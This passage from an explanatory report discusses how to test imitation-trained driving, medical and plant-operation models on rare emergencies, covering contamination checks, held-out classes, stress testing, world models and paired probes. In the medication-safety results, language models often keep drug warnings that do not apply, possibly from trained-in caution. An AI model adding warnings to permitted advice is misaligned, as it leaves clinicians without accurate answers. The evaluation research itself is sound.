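Exposure to a synthetic patient case can help a model about as much as exposure to a real one. In a comparison using a smaller model, adding synthetic cases to the training data raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on diseases with no real training cases. A version trained only on synthetic cases got 39.1% right, compared with 37.6% for a version trained only on real ones.

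Nearly 2,000 rare diseases had no real or synthetic cases, but RaDaR may still have been exposed to information about them. It was built on an existing language model trained on a huge amount of public text. Chen and colleagues then trained it to imitate diagnostic reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and to favor reasoning that led to correct diagnoses. They acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination.

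Like RaDaR, RareSeek was trained partly on synthetic cases. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) reports 34,666 of them in its training data. Testers therefore need to ask whether a model has seen any kind of material that mentions an event, including recordings, case reports, textbooks, databases and invented examples.

### Checking for contamination

The easiest check is to compare dates. If an event happened after the model's last stage of training ended, including any fine-tuning, the model can't have learned about it, as long as it can't search the web during the test. Older private records also work if they have never reached the developer.

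Nguyen and colleagues judged 18 of 19 evaluations of language models on rare diseases to be at high risk that the models had trained on the test data. The exception used case reports published after 2022. On those newer cases, models working without extra tools put the right diagnosis first 16% to 20% of the time. On RareBench, an older collection with a similar share of very rare diseases, the best such models scored 32% to 46%. Memorization could explain the difference, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell, because RareBench also has several patients for many of its diseases, while the newer set has almost exactly one per disease.

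Choosing a recent event also doesn't ensure that the kind of event is new to the model. If an airliner lost both engines over a city next month, no current model could have been trained on reports of it, but all of them could have been trained on accounts of Flight 1549, a similar emergency.

If the testers have the training data, they can search it for near-duplicates. For text, they can look for long runs of shared words, and then for passages with a similar meaning, since someone may have rewritten the case. For driving, they should look for the same trip, place and time, because two clips taken a few seconds apart can show the same emergency. The 726 publications that Reese and colleagues used have about seven patients each, and patients in one report may be relatives with nearly identical findings. All patients from one publication, and all clips from one trip, should go together into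 either the training data or the test.

RaDaR shows the limits of this search. Chen and colleagues have released the data they added, so anyone can search it, but this doesn't include everything the original language model was trained on. They tested RaDaR partly on reworded cases to make memorization less useful, but rewording can also hide a copy from a search for shared words.

When the training data isn't available, testers can try recall tests. They might give the model the first half of a case report and ask it to continue, or give it only the patient's age, sex and hometown and ask for the diagnosis. A correct answer from so little information would suggest that the model knew the case. For Flight 1549, testers could just mention an Airbus that hit geese after leaving LaGuardia and ask where it landed. They should also ask the same questions about cases that are certainly new, to find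 out how often the model guesses correctly.

Driving models need a slightly different test, in which testers remove the camera images. Xu and colleagues point out that on nuScenes, a simple program can score well by extending the car's past motion, without using any images of the road. If a model passes a supposed emergency without the images, the case is not a useful probe, whether or not the model has seen it before.

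Failing a recall test is much weaker evidence. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) asked six models for the main findings and genes associated with 10,892 diseases. Their recall was generally low, though the best models named over 60% of the listed genes. But a diagnostic program ranked diseases almost as well with the models' lists of findings as with lists compiled by experts. A model can therefore know a good deal about a disease even if it can't describe it in the expected words.

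The last check is to remove a whole class of event, called a held-out class, from the training data and train the model without it. This is the most expensive check because it requires retraining the model, but it gives testers control over what the model has seen. Removing individual test cases is not enough, because if testers took out one recording of a car trapped at a crossing and left in 20 others, the model could still learn what to do from those.

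### Three experiments with rare events in training

An early experiment included emergencies in the training data. In *An Intelligent Autopilot System that learns flight emergency procedures by imitating human pilots* (2016), Haitham Baomar and Peter Bentley had pilots demonstrate emergencies in a flight simulator, including engine failures, fires and rejected take-offs, and trained small neural networks on the recordings. The resulting autopilot handled these emergencies accurately after only a few examples.

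This shows that imitation can work in an emergency when the demonstrations include one, but not what the autopilot would have done in an emergency the pilots hadn't demonstrated. A separate program also chose which networks should be in control based on the current conditions, so the networks didn't have to detect that something had gone wrong. The Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's study had trouble doing that. One could turn Baomar and Bentley's experiment into a held-out test by training the system on every emergency except engine fires and then testing it on an engine fire.

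Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, came closer to this design by making some tasks rare. They fine-tuned a robot model, miniVLA, on demonstrations of ten simulated household tasks. One version had 38 to 47 demonstrations of every task. The other had all 46 demonstrations of the first task but fewer and fewer of the rest, down to five for the last. Both versions started from the same model, which had already trained on other simulated tasks.

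| Task | Demonstrations, full and reduced | Success rate, full and reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Move a bowl from beside the plate onto it | 46 and 46 | 78.9% and 56.7% |
| Put the ketchup in the basket | 42 and 15 | 67.8% and 56.7% |
| Put the alphabet soup in the basket | 47 and 11 | 68.9% and 14.4% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 39 and 9 | 28.9% and 25.6% |
| Put the bowl on top of the cabinet | 47 and 8 | 52.2% and 0% |
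| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 38 and 5 | 11.1% and 0% |

The robot put the bowl on the cabinet about half the time when trained on 47 demonstrations, but never when trained on only eight. Most of the new failures happened before the robot reached the bowl. Training more often on those eight demonstrations hardly helped, probably because repeating a demonstration doesn't show the robot anything new.

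The first row suggests a problem with the comparison. The robot had as many demonstrations of that task as before, but its success rate still fell by 22 points. The reduced set had only 154 demonstrations in total, compared with 435 in the full set, so the robot had less practice overall, including at skills that several tasks share. This must also explain some of the drop on the rare tasks. A third version of the model, trained on 154 demonstrations spread evenly over the ten tasks, would help separate the effect of rarity from the effect of having less data.

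Zhu and colleagues reduced these classes without removing any, and none of the tasks is an emergency. The clearest design for testing a class completely absent from training comes from weather forecasting. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a weather model called FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* The model learns from weather records rather than from experts, so only the experiment's design is relevant here. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that the available records don't contain one (*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*).

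The researchers trained one version of FourCastNet on all the data and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. They then tested both on category 5 storms from later years. They removed categories 3 and 4 as well so that the second version couldn't succeed by extrapolating slightly from storms in its training data.

The two versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather around the world, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. A general lack of data probably doesn't explain this failure, because it should have made the ordinary forecasts worse too.

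In further versions, the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions kept some ability to forecast category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. The equivalent for a driving model would be to remove every example of a car trapped at a crossing in one city but keep those from other cities. Passing the test in that city would show that the model could apply a lesson in a new place, but not that it could work out the lesson without any examples.

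Newer weather models can be very good at forecasting cyclones. The system in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* was trained on a special database of cyclones, and its forecasts of a storm's path are as accurate as those the best global models make more than a day later. It also predicts intensity better than specialized models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 cyclones and found that the ones in regular use improved on conventional forecasts in several respects. But these models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success doesn't contradict the experiment with FourCastNet.

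Medicine has a rougher version of a held-out class. In *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model to diagnose rare diseases. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the model put the right diagnosis first in 47.6% of cases when the disease had been in its fine-tuning data, but in only 7.0% when it had not. A system that could look diseases up got 13.8% of the unfamiliar ones right. The gap is large, but the unfamiliar diseases may also have been harder to diagnose. Checking this would require fine-tuning a second model with those diseases included and testing it on the same patients.

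### What to remove before testing a driving model

To apply this to the trapped car, testers would first have to decide how much to remove. If they removed only recordings of cars between lowered railway gates, the model could still learn from cars caught under a parking barrier or on a drawbridge. If they removed every recording with a railway gate, the model might fail because it had never learned to recognize a gate, and testers would learn little about how it handles emergencies. They could reasonably keep recordings of ordinary crossings and remove every case in which a driver has to pass a closed barrier to reach safety.

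They would then train one model on all the recordings, one without the held-out class, and one with the same number of recordings removed at random. All three should handle ordinary crossings about equally well. If only the model without the held-out class stays on the tracks, the missing examples are the likely reason. If that model drives off the tracks anyway, it can't have copied that response from a recording.

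A driving model built on a language model could still have learned what to do from text, even with the recordings removed. Few testers can afford to train a language model from scratch without that text. The rest can still run the experiment, but they should report that the class was missing only from the driving demonstrations.

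## Generating emergencies that nobody has recorded

Testers can hold out a class of event only if somebody has recorded it. A company may have no recording of a train reaching a crossing whose gates have failed to come down, and it can't get one by parking cars at crossings until this happens. Testers then have to invent the emergency. They can ask experts what might go wrong, run a simulator with many different settings, have a program search for failures, or use a model that generates traffic scenes or written cases. The first thing to check about an invented event is whether it could happen, since there is no recording to show that it has.

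### Asking experts what could go wrong

Chemical engineers imagine accidents systematically using a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which grew out of work at the British company ICI in the 1960s. A team of people who know the plant well goes through a diagram of it, one stretch of pipe at a time, and writes down what each stretch is supposed to do. The team then applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to the flow in that pipe. This produces a long list of deviations, and for each one the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next.

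Suppose the pipe carries cooling water to a jacket around a reactor, while operators slowly feed the reactor a chemical that gives off heat as it reacts.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water flows | The pump stops | The reactor overheats |
| Less | Too little water flows | Dirt blocks a strainer | The reactor slowly gets too hot |
| More | Too much water flows | A control valve sticks open | The reactor gets too cold, and the chemical builds up without reacting |
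| Reverse | Water flows backwards | The pump stops and a one-way valve leaks | The jacket drains and the reactor overheats |
| As well as | Air flows in with the water | A pump seal leaks | Air pockets leave part of the reactor uncooled |
| Other than | Steam flows instead of water | Someone opens the wrong valve | The jacket heats the reactor |

The row for "more" gives the best test. When a reactor is a little too cold, operators usually reduce the cooling and let it warm up, and recordings of normal operation probably contain many examples of this. But if a lot of the chemical has built up, warming the reactor could make it all react at once. A good operator would stop the feed and work out how much had built up before letting the temperature rise. A model that had learned only the usual correction would start warming the reactor.

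Guide words also work outside chemical plants. The gates at a railway crossing are supposed to come down before a train arrives, so "no" gives a train approaching open gates, and "part of" gives one gate down and the other still up. The open gates are a good probe too, because a model that has learned to drive on whenever the gates are up would keep going, while a good driver who noticed the train would stop.

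A HAZOP team can list only what its members can imagine, and they normally consider one deviation at a time. If a plant has 50 pipes with 20 sensible deviations each, the team has 1,000 to discuss, which is possible but takes many meetings. But those deviations form almost 500,000 pairs, and some of the worst corner cases are likely to be among them. To turn a listed deviation into a test, someone also has to work out what every instrument would show and when, usually with a plant simulator ("Testing responses to industrial upsets").

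### Sweeping through a simulator's settings

A parameter sweep starts with a scenario somebody has already thought of and varies the numbers in it. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) uses two numbers to describe a car cutting in ahead of another, its speed and the gap it leaves. A sweep could combine 20 speeds with 20 gaps, run all 400 cases and map where the tested car crashes. Neighboring cases on the map differ by one step in speed or gap, so testers can see to within one step where the crashes begin.

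A grid sweep becomes impractical when there are many variables. With 20 settings for each of six variables, the sweep needs 64 million runs, which would take about two years at one run per second. Ten variables would need about ten trillion runs. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng state that, in general, covering d variables on a grid to within an error of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ runs.

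A sweep also can't produce emergencies outside its template. No combination of speeds and gaps will make a trailer come loose. Even within the template, a sweep treats every combination alike, although real drivers seldom choose the most dangerous ones. Sarkar and Czarnecki instead model drivers who care to varying degrees about leaving a safe gap, avoiding a collision and getting ahead. When they reduce the concern for safety, or even make it negative, the model produces reckless cut-ins that are missing from most recordings but still follow from a recognizable way of driving.

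### Searching for failures that are also likely

A program can learn by trial and error which combinations of conditions make the tested system fail, without trying them all. The best-known version is adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) set out in detail in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. The program needs a simulator, a definition of failure, and an estimate of the likelihood of disturbances such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or sudden movements by pedestrians. It produces a sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

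Finding some failure is usually easy. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely failure. Write xₜ for the disturbance at step t, sₜ for the state of the simulation, and p(xₜ | sₜ) for how likely that disturbance is in that state. The objective is to

maximize ∏ p(xₜ | sₜ), on condition that the run ends in a failure.

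The program learns this from a reward with three parts. A run that ends in a failure earns a fixed bonus. A run that ends without one gets a penalty equal to its distance from a failure, so a near miss scores better than an uneventful drive. At every step before the end, the program also receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward is highest for the most likely path to a failure. If one crash requires ten disturbances with a one-in-ten chance each, and another requires two with a one-in-a-hundred chance each, the program should settle on the second, which is a million times more likely.

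Lee and colleagues used the method to find near-collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots when two aircraft get too close. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) then applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The car followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of hand-written rules, so it hadn't learned from drivers. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and it caused a collision in all three versions of the scene.

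Only one of these collisions was useful, because it revealed that the car ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road, which left it too little time to react. In the other two, a pedestrian turned toward the car, and Koren and colleagues conclude that such crashes don't show designers what to improve. The collisions were also likely only under a simple model in which pedestrians tend to keep walking the same way whatever the car does, although real pedestrians often stop when they see a car coming.

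Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search tends to produce unavoidable crashes, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and to repeat the same kinds of crash. They changed the reward so that a crash counted only if the car had broken safety rules for more than a set share of the run. These rules define a safe distance and require the car to brake when it gets too close. The car was not at fault in most of the crashes found with the original reward. With the new reward, it had broken the rules in every crash, and in most cases for over a quarter of the run. To reduce the repetition, they also rewarded crashes that differed from earlier ones.

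But a car can follow rules like these and still do the wrong thing. The rules concern braking and keeping a distance, and a stationary car satisfies them. A car waiting on railway tracks would satisfy them until the train hit it, so the search would discard the failure that the crossing probe is meant to find.

Lee and colleagues' differential version of the method could help. It runs two systems through the same disturbances and looks for a case where one fails and the other doesn't. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was replacing, but testers could compare a driving model with a reference driver. The search would then skip crashes that the reference driver couldn't avoid either. It would also miss avoidable crashes if the reference driver couldn't avoid them, so that driver would have to be able to break through a gate.

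The search can also find no failures even when some exist. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a program rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never cause a failure. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that the search may settle on one type of failure and leave the rest unexplored. People who know the job can suggest where else to look, and *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) builds such suggestions into the search.

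Testers still have to work out why the model failed in the emergencies the search finds. They learn little about imitation from a crash caused by a noisy sensor. The most relevant crashes are those in which the model did what drivers usually do when a good driver would have done something else.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng use the term "curse of rarity" for the problem that dangerous events are so uncommon that most data contain almost no information about them. The rarer the event, the more data it takes to learn anything about it. This differs from the curse of dimensionality, which comes from having too many variables. A game of Go can unfold in around 10³⁶⁰ different ways, yet programs have learned to play it extremely well. Every game has a winner and a loser, so a program can learn something from each one. A program learning to cause car crashes may have to go through millions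 of drives before a crash occurs.

Feng, Sun and colleagues tackle both problems in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their simulation of a two-lane highway with natural traffic, the tested car crashed about once in six million 400-meter drives. They wanted to train the surrounding cars to cause trouble more often, while keeping track of how likely that trouble would be in reality.

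Their method goes roughly like this:

1. Simulate traffic in which the surrounding cars behave as drivers do in large sets of recordings.
2. At each moment, estimate whether a crash could happen within the next second or so.
3. Delete all the moments when it couldn't, and join the remaining ones together.
4. Train a neural network on what is left, so that it learns when a nearby car should do something dangerous, and with what probability.

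Joining the critical moments helps training because the reward comes only at the end of a drive. If a car cuts in and a crash follows three seconds later, ordinary training has to pass the credit back through dozens of moments in which nothing important happened. Deleting those moments puts the cut-in next to the crash.

Feng and colleagues tested whether this made a difference by training two otherwise identical networks, one on all the data and the other on only the critical moments, and rewarding both for causing crashes. The selection removed 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on all the data made no progress, while the other learned to cause crashes. In one crash, three cars boxed in the tested car as one cut in ahead of it, another moved across from behind and a third sped up. Each of these maneuvers is common, but together they make a corner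 case that a sweep of one car's speed and gap would never have reached.

| Test | Tests needed with natural traffic | Tests needed with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | About 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | About 940 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
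| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real Lincoln drove among virtual cars. It ran Autoware, an open-source system that relied largely on hand-written planning rules, so these results are about the testing method and don't show how well an imitator copes. Feng and colleagues report a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times, measured by the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, after weighting the results back to real frequencies ("What a test without failures shows"). This speed-up doesn't mean that the method finds thousands of times as many kinds of emergency.

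The method is also limited in what it can vary. Engineers sometimes describe a driving scenario in six layers, and this study mainly covers two of them, the shape of the road and the things moving on it. The surrounding cars can speed up, slow down or change lanes, but more training won't produce other kinds of events, such as a railway gate coming down.

### Generating traffic scenes with world models

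Testers can vary much more with a driving world model, which predicts what a car's sensors would record next, given what the car does. If the tested car turns left, the generated scene changes to match, so testers can run a closed-loop test on a street that doesn't exist.

Waymo (2026) introduced its own world model in February, adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive scenes. Engineers can start from a recorded drive or an ordinary dashcam video, change the road layout or the behavior of other road users, or describe what they want in words. The model then generates camera images and matching lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers). Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

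The elephant is a striking demonstration but, like a moose on the road, a poor test of whether a model has learned what experts do. The truck is more promising, because getting past it might require crossing a line that cars normally stay behind.

Waymo describes the results as highly realistic but gives no measurements. Independent researchers have tested several open research models, which may be much weaker than Waymo's. For *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), ten people rated generated driving videos from 1 to 10. Average scores were about 2 to 3, and the best model for physical plausibility got 2.58. The raters looked for faults such as objects jumping from place to place or passing through each other. *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that cars in generated collisions often don't deform, which matters for emergencies.

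Liang and colleagues also tested two existing driving models, UniAD and VAD, in the generated worlds. Both learned largely by imitating recorded drives. They scored 71% to 79% on a combined measure of safety, progress and comfort in open-loop tests, but in closed-loop tests they completed only 7% to 14% of their routes before they crashed, left the road or ran out of time.

Liang and colleagues blame the generated worlds, and the worlds clearly matter, because the completion rate almost doubled from the worst to the best. But models that imitate experts also tend to drift away from familiar situations in closed-loop tests, and the study doesn't report how these models would do on the same routes in a reliable simulator. Testers can separate the two causes somewhat by starting with ordinary drives. If a model can't get down an empty street in a generated world, its failure in a generated emergency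 is weak evidence that it hasn't learned what experts do.

Liang and colleagues found that even visually appealing generated scenes could reduce accuracy by 30% to 50% in software that detects objects or labels parts of the scene. A car might then hit a pedestrian because the generator drew the pedestrian badly. Another survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), summarizes one benchmark as showing that visual quality is not the same as task success.

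Developers may also use company simulators for training, which makes them less reliable as tests. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo wants to train its driving technology on unusual situations in these simulated worlds. This is a sensible way to make cars safer, but a car that has trained on a hundred generated elephants is not facing an unfamiliar event when it meets another in a test, even if no real Waymo has ever encountered one. Testers should therefore hold out classes of generated events from training, as they would with recorded events.

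### Having language models write the cases

For a model that advises doctors or plant operators, the test case may be a text, and a language model can write thousands of these a day. The synthetic patients that Chen and colleagues used to train RaDaR are an example.

Training a small model on the generated patients worked about as well as training it on real ones, which suggests that they were fairly realistic. But cases good enough for training may still be unsuitable for a test, because one absurd patient among 100,000 will hardly affect what a model learns, while one in a test of 20 probes can change the score by five percentage points.

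Fluent writing can also hide an impossible situation. A language model might describe a patient in deep shock who calmly gives a detailed medical history, or a tank that keeps filling with its inlet shut and its outlet open. It might give away the answer by mentioning a drug allergy that nobody would bring up unless it mattered. Experts can reduce these risks by setting the facts themselves, including the vital signs, the order of events and the acceptable responses, and leaving only the wording to the model. For a plant, a simulator should calculate the instrument readings. Another expert should then work through the finished case without seeing the intended answer.

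Language models can also help invent traffic scenes. *Learning from Risk* (2025) describes such a system. One of the paper's measures, coverage of the long tail, is the share of generated scenes that pass three thresholds for being unusual. A thousand versions of the same dangerous cut-in could all pass, so a high score wouldn't show that the system had produced many kinds of emergency.

### Could the event happen?

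An invented driving scene has to obey the laws of physics, which testers can check by calculating the forces involved. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) did this for a model trained on about 44,600 maneuvers on German highways. Its output looked realistic by the usual measures. The researchers then calculated how hard each generated car would have to accelerate and how abruptly its acceleration would change, which engineers call jerk.

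For five of the six types of maneuver, the generated cars stayed within the limits about as often as real cars did. The exception was crossing several lanes to the left in one movement. Real cars passed the checks in 84.3% of these maneuvers but generated ones in only 74.5%, and the share with acceptable sideways jerk fell from 98.3% to 76.6%. Mammen and colleagues think this is partly because the training data contained few such maneuvers. If so, generators may be least reliable for the rare events that testers most want them to produce. But generated cars crossing several lanes to the right passed overall about as often as real ones, so other causes may also contribute.

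The choice of limits also matters. About 16% of the real maneuvers to the left failed the checks, even though they had happened. One of the limits was a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², which is meant for comfortable highway driving. A driver swerving to avoid a crash may well exceed it, so a tester who applied it to emergencies would throw out some of the best cases. Tire grip is a better limit. Mammen and colleagues put it at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity on dry asphalt, or about 7.8 m/s² in any direction.

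### Could a good driver have coped?

A physically possible emergency may still be useless as a test if nobody could have got out of it. Suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) when an obstacle appears in its lane, and there is no room to steer around it. A good driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², which is within the limits of the tires. With speed v, reaction time t and braking a, the stopping distance is

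vt + v²/2a = 20 × 0.75 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 15 + 33.3 ≈ 48 m.

If the obstacle appears at 40 meters, even the good driver will hit it at 10 m/s, so we can't judge the tested model's braking from a crash at that distance. At 60 meters, the good driver stops with almost 12 meters to spare, so a model that crashes has done worse than it should have.

The test can also be too easy. A model might react just as fast but have learned from uneventful trips to brake at only 3 m/s², whatever is in front of it. It would need about 82 meters to stop.

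| Distance to the obstacle | A good driver, braking at 6 m/s² | A habitual gentle braker, at 3 m/s² | What a crash would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Hits it at 10 m/s | Hits it at about 16 m/s | Nothing about whether the model could have stopped |
| 60 m | Stops about 12 m short | Hits it at about 11 m/s | The model braked too late or too gently |
| 100 m | Stops about 52 m short | Stops about 18 m short | The model did worse than even a gentle braker |

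The good driver stops and the gentle braker crashes only when the obstacle is between 48 and 82 meters away. An obstacle at 60 meters therefore tests whether a model has learned expert competence or only surface imitation, whereas at 100 meters both drivers would stop in time.

These distances depend on road conditions and reaction time. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the good driver needs 65 meters to stop and can't avoid the obstacle at 60. A computer that can react in 0.2 seconds can stop within about 37 meters on a dry road and avoid the obstacle at 40. That would be a safety advantage, but it comes from quicker reactions and wouldn't show that the computer had learned what good drivers know.

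The speed before the obstacle appeared also matters, as it did in the Santa Monica crash. A careful driver passing a row of parked cars might have been going 15 m/s and could have stopped in 30 meters. The simulation should therefore begin far enough back to test whether the model slows down before the obstacle appears.

Outside driving, there is seldom a formula for telling whether an emergency has an acceptable response, so testers have to rely on the experts who take the same probes as the model. If none of them finds an acceptable response, the emergency isn't a fair test of whether the model has learned what experts do, though it may still be interesting for research.

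### Do the generator and the model have the same blind spots?

A generated emergency can pass both checks and still be misleading if the generator and the tested model learned from the same recordings. For example, the driving model has only seen cars stand still at lowered railway gates, and a world model trained on the same recordings may learn that gates never break and that trains never hit cars near them. If testers put the driving model on the tracks in this generated world, it will wait there, and it may pass the test because the train never comes.

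Some techniques for making generated scenes more realistic could make this problem worse. *CounterScene* (2026) creates dangerous situations by changing one road user's behavior, and its results suggest that the new behavior can stay within the patterns the world model has learned from data. This makes the scenes look natural, but they are unlikely to include anything that the data left out. The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* reports that driving world models tend to overfit their training data and do badly with new environments and rare objects. Waymo's use of Genie 3 may help, because the videos Genie 3 was trained on probably include things that no Waymo has recorded, but how much it helps with emergencies is unknown.

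Testers can look for a shared blind spot by trying out the right and wrong answers in the generator before testing the model. At the crossing, a car scripted to break through the gate should escape, and one scripted to stay on the tracks should be hit. If the gate doesn't break or the train stops in time, the generator isn't fit for this test, however good its pictures are.

Testers can also keep some real emergencies out of the generator's training data. They can then give it the first few seconds of one, generate many continuations and see whether any resemble what really happened. If none do, they shouldn't rely on the generator for that kind of emergency. They could still build the scene by hand in a conventional simulator, starting from an expert-written list of hazards. Experts miss hazards too, but they are less likely to miss the same ones as a model trained on dashcam video.

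## Changing one decisive fact in a familiar case

Even when an emergency is realistic and a good driver could have coped with it, testers may not know why a model failed. The model may have misread the scene, lacked some knowledge or followed a habit. To find out, testers can use a paired probe, two cases that share the same familiar cues but differ in one decisive fact. The usual response is right in the first case and wrong in the second.

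Two cases at a railway crossing can differ only in whether the car is short of the lowered gate or on the tracks. A model that waits in both cases is probably responding only to the gate. If it does something strange in both, it may not be able to interpret the scene. If it waits in the first and drives off the tracks in the second, it has responded to the decisive fact, which is the car's position.

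Changing only one fact is easier in a written case than in a driving test. A tester can change a patient's age by editing a few words, but moving a car onto the tracks also changes what its cameras see. Testers can reduce the effect of these visual changes by repeating the comparison with the car at several positions on each side of the crossing gate.

### Why both answers need a single score

Suppose a driving test has 20 pairs of cases, and braking is right in the first case of each pair and wrong in the second. A model that always brakes gets none of the pairs right, because it never changes its response. It still gets 20 of the 40 cases right, which might be mistaken for partial understanding. A model that tossed a coin to decide whether to brake or drive on would also get about half the cases right, and about a quarter of the pairs.

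Testers can't work out the pair score from the two separate scores. If a model gets a share a of the original cases right and a share b of the changed ones, the share of pairs P can be anywhere in the range

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P ≤ min(a, b).

If a and b are both 50%, the model may have got half the pairs right or none of them.

A good pair score can still be misleading if the model changes its response whenever something looks odd. Control pairs guard against this by changing an irrelevant fact. If the lowered gate is blue, for example, the response should stay the same.

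| What the model does | Waiting at a normal lowered gate | On the tracks, gate lowered | Waiting at a blue lowered gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Always drives on | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Drives on if anything looks unusual | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Drives on only if it is on the tracks | Right | Right | Right |

The irrelevant change should be about as striking as the decisive one. If testers changed only the color of a distant house, the third model in the table might not react and would therefore pass.

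Experts also need to check that the decisive change reverses the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six language models tried to make a small, plausible change to each of 150 medical questions so that a different, specified answer became right. Only 228 of the 900 attempts worked. In 57% of the failures, the change wasn't enough to alter the answer, and in another 26% the model changed more than it needed to.

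### Patients who differ in one respect

Rules about prescribing drugs are a good source of pairs, because many apply only to certain patients. One such rule is to give older adults a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol if their creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 milliliters per minute. The rule doesn't apply to a patient with a clearance of 52.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns rules like this into a test called MedPIC-Bench, and experts checked every question. The researchers gave 28 language models 89 pairs of cases without saying that the cases were linked. On average, the models got 45.1% of the questions in this part of the test right, but only 20.0% of the pairs. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 69.9% of the questions and 48.3% of the pairs.

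Most models were better at giving a warning than at withdrawing it. Gemma 3 27B, a general model from Google, was right in 53.5% of the cases where a warning applied but in only 10.3% of those where it didn't. It got both cases right in 5.6% of the pairs, so it behaved rather like a model that always warns. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, did better on both kinds of case, with 76.1% and 32.4%, but the gap between them was just as wide. Google has not published full details of how it trained these models.

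Of the responses that wrongly kept a warning, 85.6% mentioned the decisive change in the patient's information. In the tramadol case, the medical model Lingshu-32B correctly wrote that none of the listed painkillers needed a lower dose, then chose tramadol because of a general concern about weak kidneys. This looks like surface imitation, but another possible explanation is that developers train models to be cautious about medical advice, which could make them less likely to withdraw a warning.

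Pairs can also test diagnosis. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions, each with an original and a version whose key findings are changed so that a different disease is the right answer. The pairs test for the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar approach when it no longer works. OpenAI's GPT-5, whose full training data is not public, diagnosed 54.3% of the original patients correctly but got both patients right in only 15.8% of the pairs.

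GPT-5 failed the other pairs in three ways. In about 28% of all pairs, it got the first patient right and then gave the second one the same diagnosis, which is the error the test is designed to find. In about 10%, it changed its diagnosis but chose another wrong one. In another 46% or so, it misdiagnosed the first patient, so those pairs are weak evidence of whether it was stuck on a familiar answer. This was common partly because the researchers chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely.

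### The patient without a brain

mARC, short for medical abstraction and reasoning corpus, tests for the same effect with single questions instead of pairs. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue suggests an answer that the rest of the case makes wrong.

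One question describes a lethargic 40-year-old who takes warfarin and aspirin, both of which make bleeding more likely. A doctor would normally worry about bleeding in the brain. But this patient has an invented condition called Nobrain syndrome, an extreme form of anencephaly in which the whole brain is missing. The options include a CT scan to look for bleeding, a treatment to reverse the warfarin, and asking for more of the patient's history, which is the intended answer. In the preprint version of the paper by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o chose to reverse the warfarin on the grounds of suspected bleeding inside the skull.

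Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, put the structure of this question into symbols. Write C for the cue (the patient takes blood thinners), H for the usual conclusion (there is a brain bleed), B for the blocking fact (there is no brain) and K for basic medical knowledge, including that a brain bleed requires a brain. Then

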